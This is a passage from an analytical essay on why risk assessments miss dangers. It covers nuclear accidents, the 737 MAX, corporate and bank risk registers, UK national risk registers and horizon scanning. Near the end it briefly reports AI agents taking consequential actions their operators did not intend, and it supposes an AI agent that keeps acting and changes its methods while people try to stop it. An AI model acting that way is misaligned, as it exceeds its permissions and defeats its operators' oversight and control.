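Omissions can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. The main part of WASH-1400 gave little credit to operators who improvise, but improvising operators saved the reactor at Browns Ferry. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the overall risk estimate was too high or too low.

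### What the Lewis group said about completeness

Lewis and colleagues thought that event trees and fault trees could not, in principle, be complete. They asked whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had omitted only small contributions to risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

By 1978 nobody had found a new sequence of that size, although engineers had recalculated several old ones. American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years without a core melt. Some members concluded that unidentified sequences might raise the estimated risk by a small factor, but not by a factor of ten or more. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel, another physicist in the group, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

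The operating record was too short to distinguish a core-melt rate of 1 in 300 per reactor per year from the study's 1 in 20,000. At the higher rate, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no core melts in 300 reactor-years.

Lewis and colleagues recommended analysing common-cause failures by starting from the events that trigger them. They listed fire, earthquakes, acts of violence, explosions and missiles, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and tsunamis, and tornadoes and hurricanes. A plant with good defences against each of these would depend less on estimates of how safeguards fail together. The approach still needs a complete list, but a list of eight kinds of event is much easier to check than thousands of combinations of broken parts.

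The power industry's research institute, EPRI, defended the original numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that WASH-1400 could have understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and had probably overstated it. The NRC still withdrew its endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary. According to a later NRC history, the study team had presented very low probabilities there with more assurance than the data allowed.

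### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, less than seven months after the Lewis group reported, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water kept escaping. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow because one instrument appeared to show that the system had too much water. About half the core melted, although the containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

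WASH-1400 had covered much of this, and its list of risks was better than the one that guided the NRC's work. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the study had named small leaks and human error as important but that the NRC's research and regulatory groups had not changed their priorities to match.

The operators' mistake was harder to represent. An error rate can describe how often a worker forgets to reopen a valve, but at Three Mile Island, trained people drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading instruments and then turned down a safeguard that was working. Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might make an accident much worse in ways that are inherently hard to analyse. One false belief can also lead an operator to disable several safeguards, so the belief is itself a common cause of their failure.

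Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve in September 1977, but it caused no serious harm. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that an engineer at the company that designed both reactors had then urged it to send customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so before the accident, so the risk was not shared with the operators in Pennsylvania.

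### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. Its emergency generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level, while the main buildings stood at 10 metres. The water knocked out nearly all the generators and much of the battery power. Fuel melted in three reactors, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

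The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima Daiichi plant, had produced estimates of tsunami height much higher than the one its engineers had designed for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) gives the figures.

| Estimate | Tsunami height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 3.1 m | Level at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile | Designed the plant for this height |
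| Reassessment, 2009 | 6.1 m | A 2002 method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, with newer seabed and tide data | Raised some pump motors |
| Trial calculation, 2007 to 2009 | About 15 m | A magnitude 8.3 earthquake just offshore | Asked the engineering society to review the method |

The society's method relied on historical records, which included no large earthquake in the stretch of the Japan Trench opposite the plant, so its standard model assumed that no earthquake there would cause a tsunami. Engineers could apply the model correctly, with the best available data, and still never get a tsunami height of 15 metres. The trial calculation used a model from a government earthquake research body that did not depend only on records from that stretch.

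TEPCO and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, decided that the 15-metre result needed further study. The engineering society was still reviewing its models in March 2011. TEPCO took no temporary precautions, and the regulator did not ask for any. Japanese plants had to review their safety every ten years, but the rules did not require them to reassess outside hazards such as tsunamis.

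A similar gap existed for loss of power. TEPCO's plans for severe accidents assumed that workers would soon restore the main supply and that batteries would always work. The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) says the regulator told plant operators that they need not consider a complete blackout, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. The regulator then asked the operators to write the justification themselves. The commissioners, appointed by Japan's parliament, had to use their legal powers to obtain the evidence.

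This makes the blackout an excluded risk, because officials used a rule on scope to keep it out. The commissioners say that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. They say TEPCO resisted new rules because it worried that they would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

The assumption that failures would be independent also contributed. TEPCO's risk studies did not treat flooding as a common cause of failure, and they considered one reactor at a time, which the IAEA says was normal practice internationally. Yet in 1991 a corroded pipe at the plant had leaked water into a room containing emergency power equipment. In the 2011 flood, one air-cooled generator survived at Unit 6, and operators used it to keep Units 5 and 6 cool.

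The commissioners call the Fukushima accident "manmade" and its direct causes foreseeable. They judged this after the event, when hindsight bias is strong, and the IAEA notes that Japanese scientists had not thought a magnitude 9.0 earthquake credible off that coast. But before the disaster, TEPCO already had the result of the trial calculation, in which a much smaller earthquake produced a wave about as high as the one that hit the plant.

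### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and read only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser about four times as far.

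Boeing's engineers assessed what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, including a stabiliser movement to the system's full limit. They rated the result "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" on the scale aircraft makers use. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would quickly notice the movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow an existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual.

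The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, examined how Boeing had tested its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS. In simulator sessions, engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger it. In a real flight, that failure would also shake the control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews faced all of this at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

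MCAS could also start again a few seconds after a pilot corrected it. Boeing had reasoned that several activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would rebalance the aircraft each time. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing had considered false activation, repeated activation and the pilots' response, but had not tested them together with the alarms that a single bad sensor would produce.

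The assumption about pilots also determined how much further analysis Boeing did. Indonesian investigators found that, because the failure was rated only "major", the rules did not require Boeing to analyse it with a fault tree. A fault tree would probably have drawn attention to the dependence on one sensor. At least one Boeing engineer had already thought of this danger and asked about it in 2015, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee.

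### Learning after the accident

Defenders of risk assessment can reply that engineers extended it after each of these failures. American regulators wrote detailed fire rules after Browns Ferry, and after Three Mile Island they paid much more attention to training and control-room design. Japan's new nuclear regulator introduced rules in 2013 for prolonged blackouts and the loss of several safeguards to one cause, and it made plant operators reassess the risks from tsunamis, volcanoes, tornadoes and forest fires. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the nose rises too high. Despite their criticisms, Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to use event trees and fault trees more widely.

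This is a good argument for keeping the method, since nobody has shown that engineers would have found more dangers without it. But the improvements did not spread reliably. TEPCO began its risk studies in the early 1990s, more than fifteen years after Browns Ferry, and the IAEA found that the studies did not consider fires or internal flooding. The Japanese commissioners complain that officials revised nuclear law only piecemeal, in response to accidents, and so left predictable risks unaddressed.

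Learning from accidents can also be too slow. After the Lion Air crash, the US aviation regulator estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the aircraft were not fixed. It let them keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed before the software was ready.

Nuclear engineers were fortunate to learn so much from Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island with fairly little harm to human health. If the first serious failure of a technology could be very harmful, its developers need to learn as much as possible from smaller events. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed encountered the same fault, switched off the electric stabiliser control and landed safely. Davis-Besse and the 1991 leak at Fukushima were similar opportunities to learn. However, developers cannot count on getting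 such warnings. When safeguards fail independently, engineers usually see many partial failures before a complete one, but a common cause can defeat every safeguard the first time it occurs.

Developers also need to decide in advance what they will do while experts argue over an alarming estimate. TEPCO had reasons to doubt the 15-metre figure, and rebuilding a plant after every trial calculation would waste a lot of money. But TEPCO could have made the generator rooms watertight or placed a spare generator on higher ground before the review was finished, and either would have been a much smaller commitment.

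## Company risk registers and disclosures checked against later losses

Companies can supply the wider sample of risk lists that inquiries lack. Many keep risk registers whether or not they later come to harm, and regulators require listed companies to publish their main risks every year.

### How enterprise risk management works

*Enterprise risk management* means collecting and handling a company's risks in one process, instead of leaving each department to handle its own. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012) quotes a definition from the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, which covers "risks from all sources". The process usually has five steps. A hypothetical group of forty hotels going through them in 2018 will serve as an example.

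1. The risk manager starts with a list of categories, often last year's register or a standard set such as strategic, financial, operational and legal risks. If none of the headings brings disease to mind, the later steps may contain no prompt for it.
2. The manager interviews department heads and holds workshops. One hotel manager worked in Hong Kong during the SARS outbreak of 2003 and remembers the empty rooms, but the workshops are for head-office staff. The risk is unshared.
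3. Participants score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiply the two numbers. A rare disaster can end up near the bottom.
4. The manager merges similar entries from different hotels. "Stomach bug among guests" and "kitchen fire" both become "business interruption", with a scenario in which one hotel closes for a month. A pandemic that empties all forty is now misrepresented.
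5. The board receives the ten entries with the highest scores. The rest stay on a longer list that directors may never see.

Scoring can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, even though it looks like the most objective of these steps. In this invented example, the top impact score covers any loss above £10 million.

| Risk | Likelihood × impact | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Average yearly loss |
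|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of trained staff | 4 × 3 = 12 | 60% | £2 million | £1.2 million |
| Fire closes one hotel | 2 × 4 = 8 | 5% | £8 million | £0.4 million |
| Pandemic empties every hotel | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3% | £400 million | £12 million |

The pandemic has the lowest score and by far the highest average loss. The scale stops at 5, so a £400 million loss gets the same rating as an £11 million one. If the board sees only risks that score 8 or more, a risk that could bankrupt the company is left out without anyone having decided to exclude it.

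Risk specialists also help decide which dangers they are responsible for. Mikes, who studied them, describes them sometimes expanding and sometimes limiting that responsibility. A danger that falls between two departments can easily end up with nobody responsible for it.

### Pandemics in American company filings

Outsiders rarely see a company's risk register. But most companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, Form 10-K, with a section on "risk factors" that could hurt the business or its share price. Shareholders can sue over a risk that managers knew about and did not disclose, so managers have a strong incentive to list too many risks.

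Two finance researchers used these sections to check how many companies had warned of a pandemic before Covid-19. They took the 10-K filings from 2018 and left out health care and pharmaceutical companies, which write about disease as part of their ordinary business. Many small companies were also missing because they don't have to include the section. The researchers used software to search the risk sections of the remaining 2,427 filings for 18 terms, including "pandemic", "epidemic", "infectious disease", "health concerns", "avian flu", "SARS", "Ebola" and "corona virus".

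Only 509 filings, just under 21%, contained any of the terms. "Pandemic" appeared in 12.6% and "epidemic" in 6.6%, while "coronavirus" appeared in none. Companies that used such terms used them about twice on average. The insurer CNO Financial Group used "pandemic" more than any other company, but in its two paragraphs on the subject it did little more than acknowledge that one could happen.

A long discussion of risks could still miss the category. Southwest Airlines wrote 4,538 words about its risks and listed fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, hurricanes, terrorism and computer viruses, but used none of the 18 terms. The four filings with the most mentions all came from companies that did most of their business in Asia, where SARS had been worst. Their experience of SARS seems to have led them to include the category.

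Three quarters of restaurant and hotel companies used at least one term, as did 68% of food companies and half of the makers of sweets and soft drinks. The share was about 30% in retail, under 6% in oil, and zero in coal, gold, textiles, and shipbuilding and railway equipment.

The researchers then compared each industry's share with its average stock return from 3 February to 23 March 2020, when markets collapsed. If managers had understood their exposure, the industries that warned most should have fallen furthest, which would give a negative correlation. The correlation was slightly positive, at 0.137. Oil companies had hardly mentioned pandemics and lost nearly 60% of their value, the worst result of any industry. Food and soft-drink companies had mentioned them often and held up better than almost every other industry.

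A correlation of 0.137 is weak evidence of a positive relationship. It is based on only about 45 industries, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which is compatible with no relationship or a slight one in either direction. The result does count against a strong negative correlation, which good foresight across industries should have produced.

It also isn't evidence about individual companies, since a hotel chain that warned investors may have prepared better than one that did not. Other events affected share prices in those weeks too. Saudi Arabia and Russia began an oil price war in March 2020, so some of the oil companies' losses had little to do with their exposure to disease.

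Some of the search terms may also have matched warnings about other dangers. A poultry company that mentions avian flu may mean the risk to its chickens, and a soft-drink maker's "health concerns" may be about sugar. If so, fewer than 21% of the companies had warned of a human pandemic, and the high figures for food and drink are overstated. However, a company could have covered the danger of a pandemic without using any of the 18 words, for example by planning for the closure of all its sites, which would raise the true figure.

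Even with these problems, the check avoids two weaknesses of inquiries, because the companies wrote the filings before anyone knew of Covid-19 and the sample includes companies that did well. But the check covers only one event, which the researchers chose because it had happened. Pandemics had been near the top of official British risk lists for over a decade, so most of these companies missed the risk because someone left it out or never passed it on, rather than because nobody had imagined it.

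### The positions missing from UBS's reports

Published filings only indirectly reflect the documents managers use. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, regulators examined those documents at the Swiss bank UBS, which had written down about $42.8 billion.

UBS reported on the causes of its write-downs to its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, in April 2008 and published a summary for shareholders. The bank's own lawyers and internal auditors prepared the report, with help from outside law firms and the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. UBS had reasons to be lenient with itself, but the regulator also made its own inquiries, and the Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirms UBS's conclusions "in all relevant aspects".

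Subprime mortgages are home loans to people with weak credit records. Banks pooled them into bonds, pooled the bonds again into *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), and divided each CDO into layers. The lowest layer takes the first losses, and the top layer, called "super senior", loses money only once the layers below it are used up. Rating agencies gave the top layer their best grade, AAA. It paid so little interest that few outside investors wanted it, so the UBS traders who built CDOs kept it. They held about $50 billion of it when the crisis began and lost about $21.7 billion on it, the bank's largest single source of loss.

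UBS relied mainly on stress tests and on *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a set of investments could lose over a short period, excluding the very worst outcomes. Because the super senior layers had AAA ratings and UBS had bought protection against losses on many of them, the bank treated them as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to the total. A limit on value at risk therefore could not stop traders from buying another billion dollars' worth.

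Reports to senior managers also showed investments net of protection, so any holding UBS considered fully protected did not appear at all. Yet some of this protection covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a holding's value. If a $1 billion holding with 2% protection lost 30% of its value, the protection would pay $20 million and the bank would lose the other $280 million, although the report had shown an exposure of zero. Even 4% protection on the entire $50 billion would have paid out only $2 billion.

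A simple ceiling on the face value of the holdings would have worked even if the risk model was wrong, but most of UBS's business lines had none. Staff approved the protection deals one at a time, after the bank had taken on the CDOs. A formal review of the whole business might have led to a ceiling, and one was in preparation in mid-2007 when the market collapsed.

Other safeguards shared the same optimistic assumption. The stress tests used historical statistics, and UBS had discarded harsher settings as unrealistic. UBS bought some protection from specialist insurers that had covered many similar CDOs, so a fall in the housing market would weaken the insurers just when UBS needed them to pay. This is a common-cause failure, like a flood that disables two reactor pumps in the same room. FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes* reports that another part of the bank kept spare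 cash in $25 billion to $30 billion of securities, 95% of it tied to US assets. UBS assumed it could sell these securities within a month at an acceptable price, but it could not.

UBS's risk categories covered mortgages and market losses, so a reader checking them for gaps would have found none. But its reports treated each holding as a safe bond with a small, well-insured chance of loss, when the bank had in effect made one very large bet on American housing. The bank could have built up the $50 billion position even if every manager had enforced every value-at-risk limit.

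UBS had part of the missing knowledge. In 2007, its research analysts published gloomy material on subprime loans, including a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade press article, recounts that the teams trading these products were meanwhile asking for higher risk limits. But the analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer, so sharing their work more widely might not have been enough. Internal auditors came closer to identifying the risk when they told a risk committee that a CDO's lower layers could vanish suddenly in a falling market, leaving the AAA layer exposed. The committee asked for a detailed study, which arrived after the crisis had begun.

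The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk staff had deliberately looked away, and wrote that nobody could have foreseen the crisis's practical effects or speed. The commission acknowledges that supervisors also missed the danger, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Its account of the reporting system depends much less on hindsight. In 2006, no report to senior managers gave the bank's total exposure before subtracting protection, though anyone at the bank could have asked for it.

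In 2008 UBS took its US mortgage holdings out of its value-at-risk calculations. The trade-press article *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* quotes the bank's explanation that the measure was not "an appropriate risk control tool" for investments that are hard to sell.

### Registers as proof of diligence

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, thinks lists like these are often poor because they also serve to protect people from blame. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he distinguishes primary risk, such as the danger that a company's accounts are wrong, from secondary risk, such as the danger that the auditor will be blamed for it. He argues that professionals and organisations have been putting more and more of their effort into secondary risk.

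If something goes wrong, a risk register protects managers even if it was incomplete, because it is a dated record that they identified risks, named owners and held reviews. Managers therefore have little reason to spend time on a danger that nobody expects them to have listed. They also have some reason to avoid recording a danger they cannot control, since a written warning with no response looks worse afterwards than no warning.

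After the financial crisis, Power's *The risk management of nothing* (2009) applied the argument to enterprise risk management, which had followed the "logic of the audit trail" and coped badly with connections between organisations. Power concludes that, at worst, the security it offers is "illusory". The proposed alternatives include bringing together people from different parts of an organisation to trace a decision's possible consequences. Eight to Late's summary of the paper notes that such discussions are uncomfortable, whereas checking that staff followed procedures is reassuring.

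The argument is plausible, but the evidence in the 2004 lecture is mostly examples, such as university references that became blander as their writers grew more cautious. In a later essay, *Artefacts of risk management* in Risk & Regulation, Power treats the strength of the effect as a question for research and accepts that well-designed checklists save lives in cockpits and operating theatres. On this account, risk registers are partly tools that people use to control danger and partly records that let others judge those people afterwards.

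UBS partly fits the argument. Its internal auditors repeatedly criticised the bank's approval procedures and computer systems, but they investigated the investment bank many times without warning about subprime securities. Traders also pressed risk controllers to finish quickly. Yet the managers seem to have believed their figures. They kept buying CDOs in the second quarter of 2007, and people mainly protecting themselves from blame probably would not have done that.

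The pandemic filings support Power's argument less strongly than they first appear to. Companies write 10-Ks for investors and, with lawsuits in mind, for courts, whereas they write internal registers for staff who have to act on them. A company might therefore keep a detailed pandemic plan that it never mentions to shareholders. Power's argument would predict vague disclosures, but such disclosures cannot show that internal registers were equally vague. Few researchers have seen enough internal registers to settle the question.

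### AI risk in British annual reports

The same difficulty affects attempts to learn about newer dangers from company reports. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to examine 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 companies listed in Britain, most of which use AI rather than build it. Software first picked out passages containing AI-related words. The model then flagged the passages that described a risk from AI, sorted the risks into ten categories, and rated how specific the company had been. To count as "substantive", a passage had to explain how the harm could arise and name a concrete response, such as a budget or a required audit.

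| Year of publication | Reports that mention a risk from AI | Reports with substantive AI risk disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

Jaworski and Sutton compared the model's answers with a person's labels for 474 passages. The model found 97% of the risk passages and was right about 82% of the passages it marked as risks. It agreed much less well with the person about which of the ten categories applied, so the totals are more reliable than the breakdown by category.

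Companies seem to have added AI to their risk lists after it became a public topic. Mentions rose sharply in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the release of ChatGPT. Only one report mentioned AI-generated misinformation in 2020, compared with 162 in 2025. Some gaps resembled the oil industry's omission of pandemics. Only 20 of the 2025 reports came from data-infrastructure companies, and more than half of those described using AI, but only 10% mentioned a risk from it. Jaworski and Sutton caution that a company may say little about a risk because it has not noticed it, because it prefers not to discuss it, or because the risk is small.

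They also tested whether their ten categories had left anything out. They had the model name the risks in 100 passages that already carried the risk label, using its own words and without seeing the categories. It succeeded with 96 passages and produced 107 different labels, many of them near-duplicates. The researchers merged these by hand into eight themes. Six matched existing categories, and the other two were close to existing ones.

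This is a useful check against careless omissions, but it could easily miss a category. The passages came from only 15 companies, most of them large. The model's instructions for recognising a risk passage gave the same ten categories as examples, and the researchers used its answers when they settled the final labels. A passage about a very different kind of risk was therefore less likely to be included in the test.

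Four of the ten existing categories did not emerge as themes, including technical failures of AI systems, which appeared in nearly a quarter of all 2025 reports. A test that missed such a common category could also miss an unlisted one.

Sample size is a further limit. If 1% of all risk passages concern a category that is not on the list, the chance that a random sample of 96 passages includes none of them is about 38% (0.99^96). With 1,000 passages, the chance would be well under 0.1%, so a larger test would probably find the category, provided nobody merged it into another theme.

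But if no company has written about a danger, the researchers will miss it however many passages they read. The test compares the taxonomy with documents whose writers may share its makers' blind spots. It can find a risk that some companies know about and the taxonomy's makers overlooked, but not one that nobody has imagined or that every company leaves out for the same reason. In 2018, a similar search of all American filings would have found pandemics, because a fifth of companies had used a related term, but a search of the coal or textile industry alone would have missed them.

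The pandemic study could reveal an omission because its risk category came from an event outside the filings. Annual reports supply hardly any such events for AI. Jaworski and Sutton read every passage the model had tagged as describing actual harm and found real AI-caused incidents in only four of the 9,821 reports.

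## National risk registers and horizon scans checked against later events

Governments can check their risk lists against many more emergencies than companies can for AI. Britain is a useful case because anyone can look up what its public risk register listed before a given event.

### Volcanic ash and space weather

In April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted and sent ash across European flight paths. *Volcanic Ash in the Atmosphere and Risks for Civil Aviation* (Alexander, 2013) reports that authorities restricted flights for just over a week, stranding more than 8.5 million passengers. British airlines' only guidance was to avoid the ash, so engineers had to work out during the crisis how much of it an aircraft could safely fly through.

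Officials had released a new edition of the public register weeks before the volcanic ash emergency, with no entry for volcanoes. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee later examined the government's use of science in four kinds of emergency: swine flu, volcanic ash, cyber attacks and solar storms. Its chair, Andrew Miller, summarised the findings in a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Westminster Hall debates in the Commons on 15th Sep 2011* (2011). The classified assessment had included the risk of natural hazards disrupting aviation until officials removed it in 2009. Earth scientists already accepted that Iceland could produce very large eruptions, and the government had received warnings, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

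Ash was therefore excluded, but it is much less clear which rule excluded it, because Miller could not find anyone who admitted responsibility for the decision. Under the criteria that officials later published, a risk had to be reasonably likely within five years and capable of causing significant harm in the UK. Ash might have failed on likelihood, since no eruption had closed British airspace before, or on impact, since grounding aircraft does not kill anyone. Without a recorded reason, later officials could not check whether it still applied.

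Knowledge also did not reach the people who made the list. The government's chief scientific adviser, John Beddington, was not directly involved in the assessment and had little to do with the horizon scanning that fed into it.

The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Main Changes to the National Risk Register* (2012) records that officials added volcanoes to the next edition. They listed explosive eruptions, which produce ash, separately from effusive ones, which release large amounts of gas. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013), published four years after officials had taken volcanoes off the list, put the chance of an explosive eruption affecting the UK at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 over five years, the same band as pandemic influenza.

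A recent disaster can make people overestimate the chance of another, which may explain part of the change. Officials added the event they had just seen, but they gave higher priority to a gas-rich eruption like that of Laki in 1783–84, which they thought somewhat less likely but more harmful.

They added severe space weather in the same edition, though no British emergency had prompted it. Solar storms had disrupted telegraph systems in 1859 and cut off Quebec's electricity for about nine hours in 1989. Beddington had begun work on the subject around the time the committee started asking questions.

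Other additions followed events more closely. Severe wildfires entered the register in 2013, after a 2011 forest fire near Bracknell, and "digital resilience failure" entered in 2026, after a worldwide IT outage in July 2024.

### How time limits and evidence rules exclude risks

The 2013 register drew on a classified list of about 80 kinds of emergency. Officials kept another 40 or so on a reserve list, because experts thought these might meet the definition of an emergency in future. They had also considered asteroid strikes on populated areas, significant earthquakes in the UK and serious outbreaks of plant disease, but left them out as too unlikely or not harmful enough. They reconsidered such exclusions every year, and by 2022 the classified assessment had a chapter covering plant disease.

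Assessing risks over five years rather than fifty barely changes the ranking of rare, steady hazards, because it lowers their probabilities by about the same proportion. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, for example, has about a 5% chance over five years and a 40% chance over fifty.

The horizon matters much more when a danger is growing. Suppose a new technology cannot cause a disaster for seven years, and after that has a 20% chance of causing one each year. Officials who look five years ahead will leave it out today and next year, however confident they are that it is coming. A five-year horizon gives planners at most five years' notice of the first dangerous year. That is enough time to write an emergency plan, but may not be enough to rebuild a power grid or train a new profession.

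Rules about evidence exclude a different set of risks. Officials estimated the likelihood of natural hazards from historical records and models where they could, but an event with no precedent has no records. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010) left a terrorist nuclear device out of the group of unconventional attacks and noted that such an attack had no historical precedent. By 2013 the register included it under catastrophic terrorist attacks, with a likelihood "low but not negligible". Terrorists had not used a nuclear device in the meantime, so officials could evidently make a rough estimate without a precedent.

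Records of past damage can also understate a danger when society has changed. A repeat of the 1859 solar storm would hit satellites, computer chips and a national grid, none of which existed then.

Hilton told Parliament in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the national risk assessment still did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The evidence came from twelve interviews with civil servants and a study of British preparations for Covid-19. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, but the complaint fits the cases above.

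Some threshold is necessary, but a reserve list is a good compromise if someone is responsible for reviewing it and recording why each entry is there.

### AI in the 2026 register

The 2026 register has no separate category for AI. Officials treat AI as something that changes other risks, for example by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. They added seven risks in July 2026, including interference in democracy and cyber attacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure and police systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026).

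The reason is a rule that separates acute risks from chronic ones. In its guide to the register, the UK Government defines acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Officials class AI as a chronic risk, and it has an entry in the government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, a separate document published in July 2025 that covers 26 risks.

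In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis did not answer yes or no, but said such scenarios were in an AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the government had recorded the danger but had not given it an entry in the main public register.

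There is a sensible case for this arrangement. The people responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make it worse. Officials also plan for consequences that many emergencies share. For example, a hospital that loses its computers needs paper records whether a criminal, a software update or an AI agent caused the failure.

But climate change is a chronic risk too, and the register has separate entries for the heatwaves and floods it makes worse. AI could have been handled the same way, with the long-term trend in one document and sudden incidents in the other. The existing entries do not obviously cover an AI incident that nobody intended. "Cyber attack" suggests a human attacker with a motive, and a scenario based on the 2024 outage suggests a fault that stays the same while engineers repair it. An AI agent might keep acting and change its methods while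 people try to stop it.

On 7 September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend in several incidents over the summer (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). On 12 October the government announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident of this kind could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are designed for, and that responding would take new expertise.

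If that is right, general plans for lost computer services were not enough. The announcement suggests that important preparation was still at an early stage several months after officials had recorded the danger. It does not prove that an entry in the July register would have produced a plan sooner, since DSIT's list may have had its own owners and plans.

### How a horizon scan works

Registers mostly cover dangers that experts can already describe in some detail. To find possible risks sooner, organisations use *horizon scanning*, an organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later. One of the longest-running examples is a yearly scan of issues that could affect wildlife and ecosystems, led by the conservation scientist William Sutherland.

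1. About two dozen participants ask their colleagues for ideas, and each submits short descriptions of a few issues. The organisers combine these into a long list.
2. Participants privately score every issue. The highest scores go to issues that are little known and likely to have large effects, so a well-known danger scores badly however serious it is.
3. The organisers keep the top few dozen. They assign each one to participants who did not propose it, who check the evidence and look for reasons to doubt it.
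4. The group meets and discusses each issue in turn.
5. Everyone scores the issues again in private, and the top 15 go into the published list.

Private scoring stops a senior participant from swaying the others, and the second round lets people change their minds without having to admit it. The first round can still drop an issue that few participants know about. Suppose one of 25 participants scores an issue at 900 out of 1,000, and the other 24, who have never heard of it, give it 100. The average is 132, and the issue drops out before the one person who knows about it has spoken. Organisers can reduce this problem by letting any participant keep a low-scoring issue in the discussion.

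### The first conservation scan, ten years on

Sutherland, Clout and colleagues (2010) published the first list in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*. Their 15 topics included tiny plastic particles in the sea, laboratory-grown meat, loss of oxygen from the oceans, and invasive lionfish. Another was volcanic eruptions at high latitudes, because melting ice reduces the weight pressing on volcanoes in places such as Iceland. The list came out in January 2010, three months before the ash cloud and the year after British officials dropped the danger from their assessment. The scientists were concerned with ecosystems rather than flights, but an official who read both lists would have had reason to ask about volcanoes.

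In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues judged what had become of the topics.

| Development by the time of the review | Number of topics |
|---|---|
| Clearly greater prominence and effects | 5 |
| Moderate development | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five successes included microplastics, laboratory-grown meat and the use of mobile devices to monitor the environment. The scan's hit rate is one third if only those five count, and nearly three quarters if issues that developed moderately also count. The lower figure is safer because the reviewers had to judge what counted as moderate, and some of them had helped make the list. One third is still respectable for a search that deliberately avoided well-known issues.

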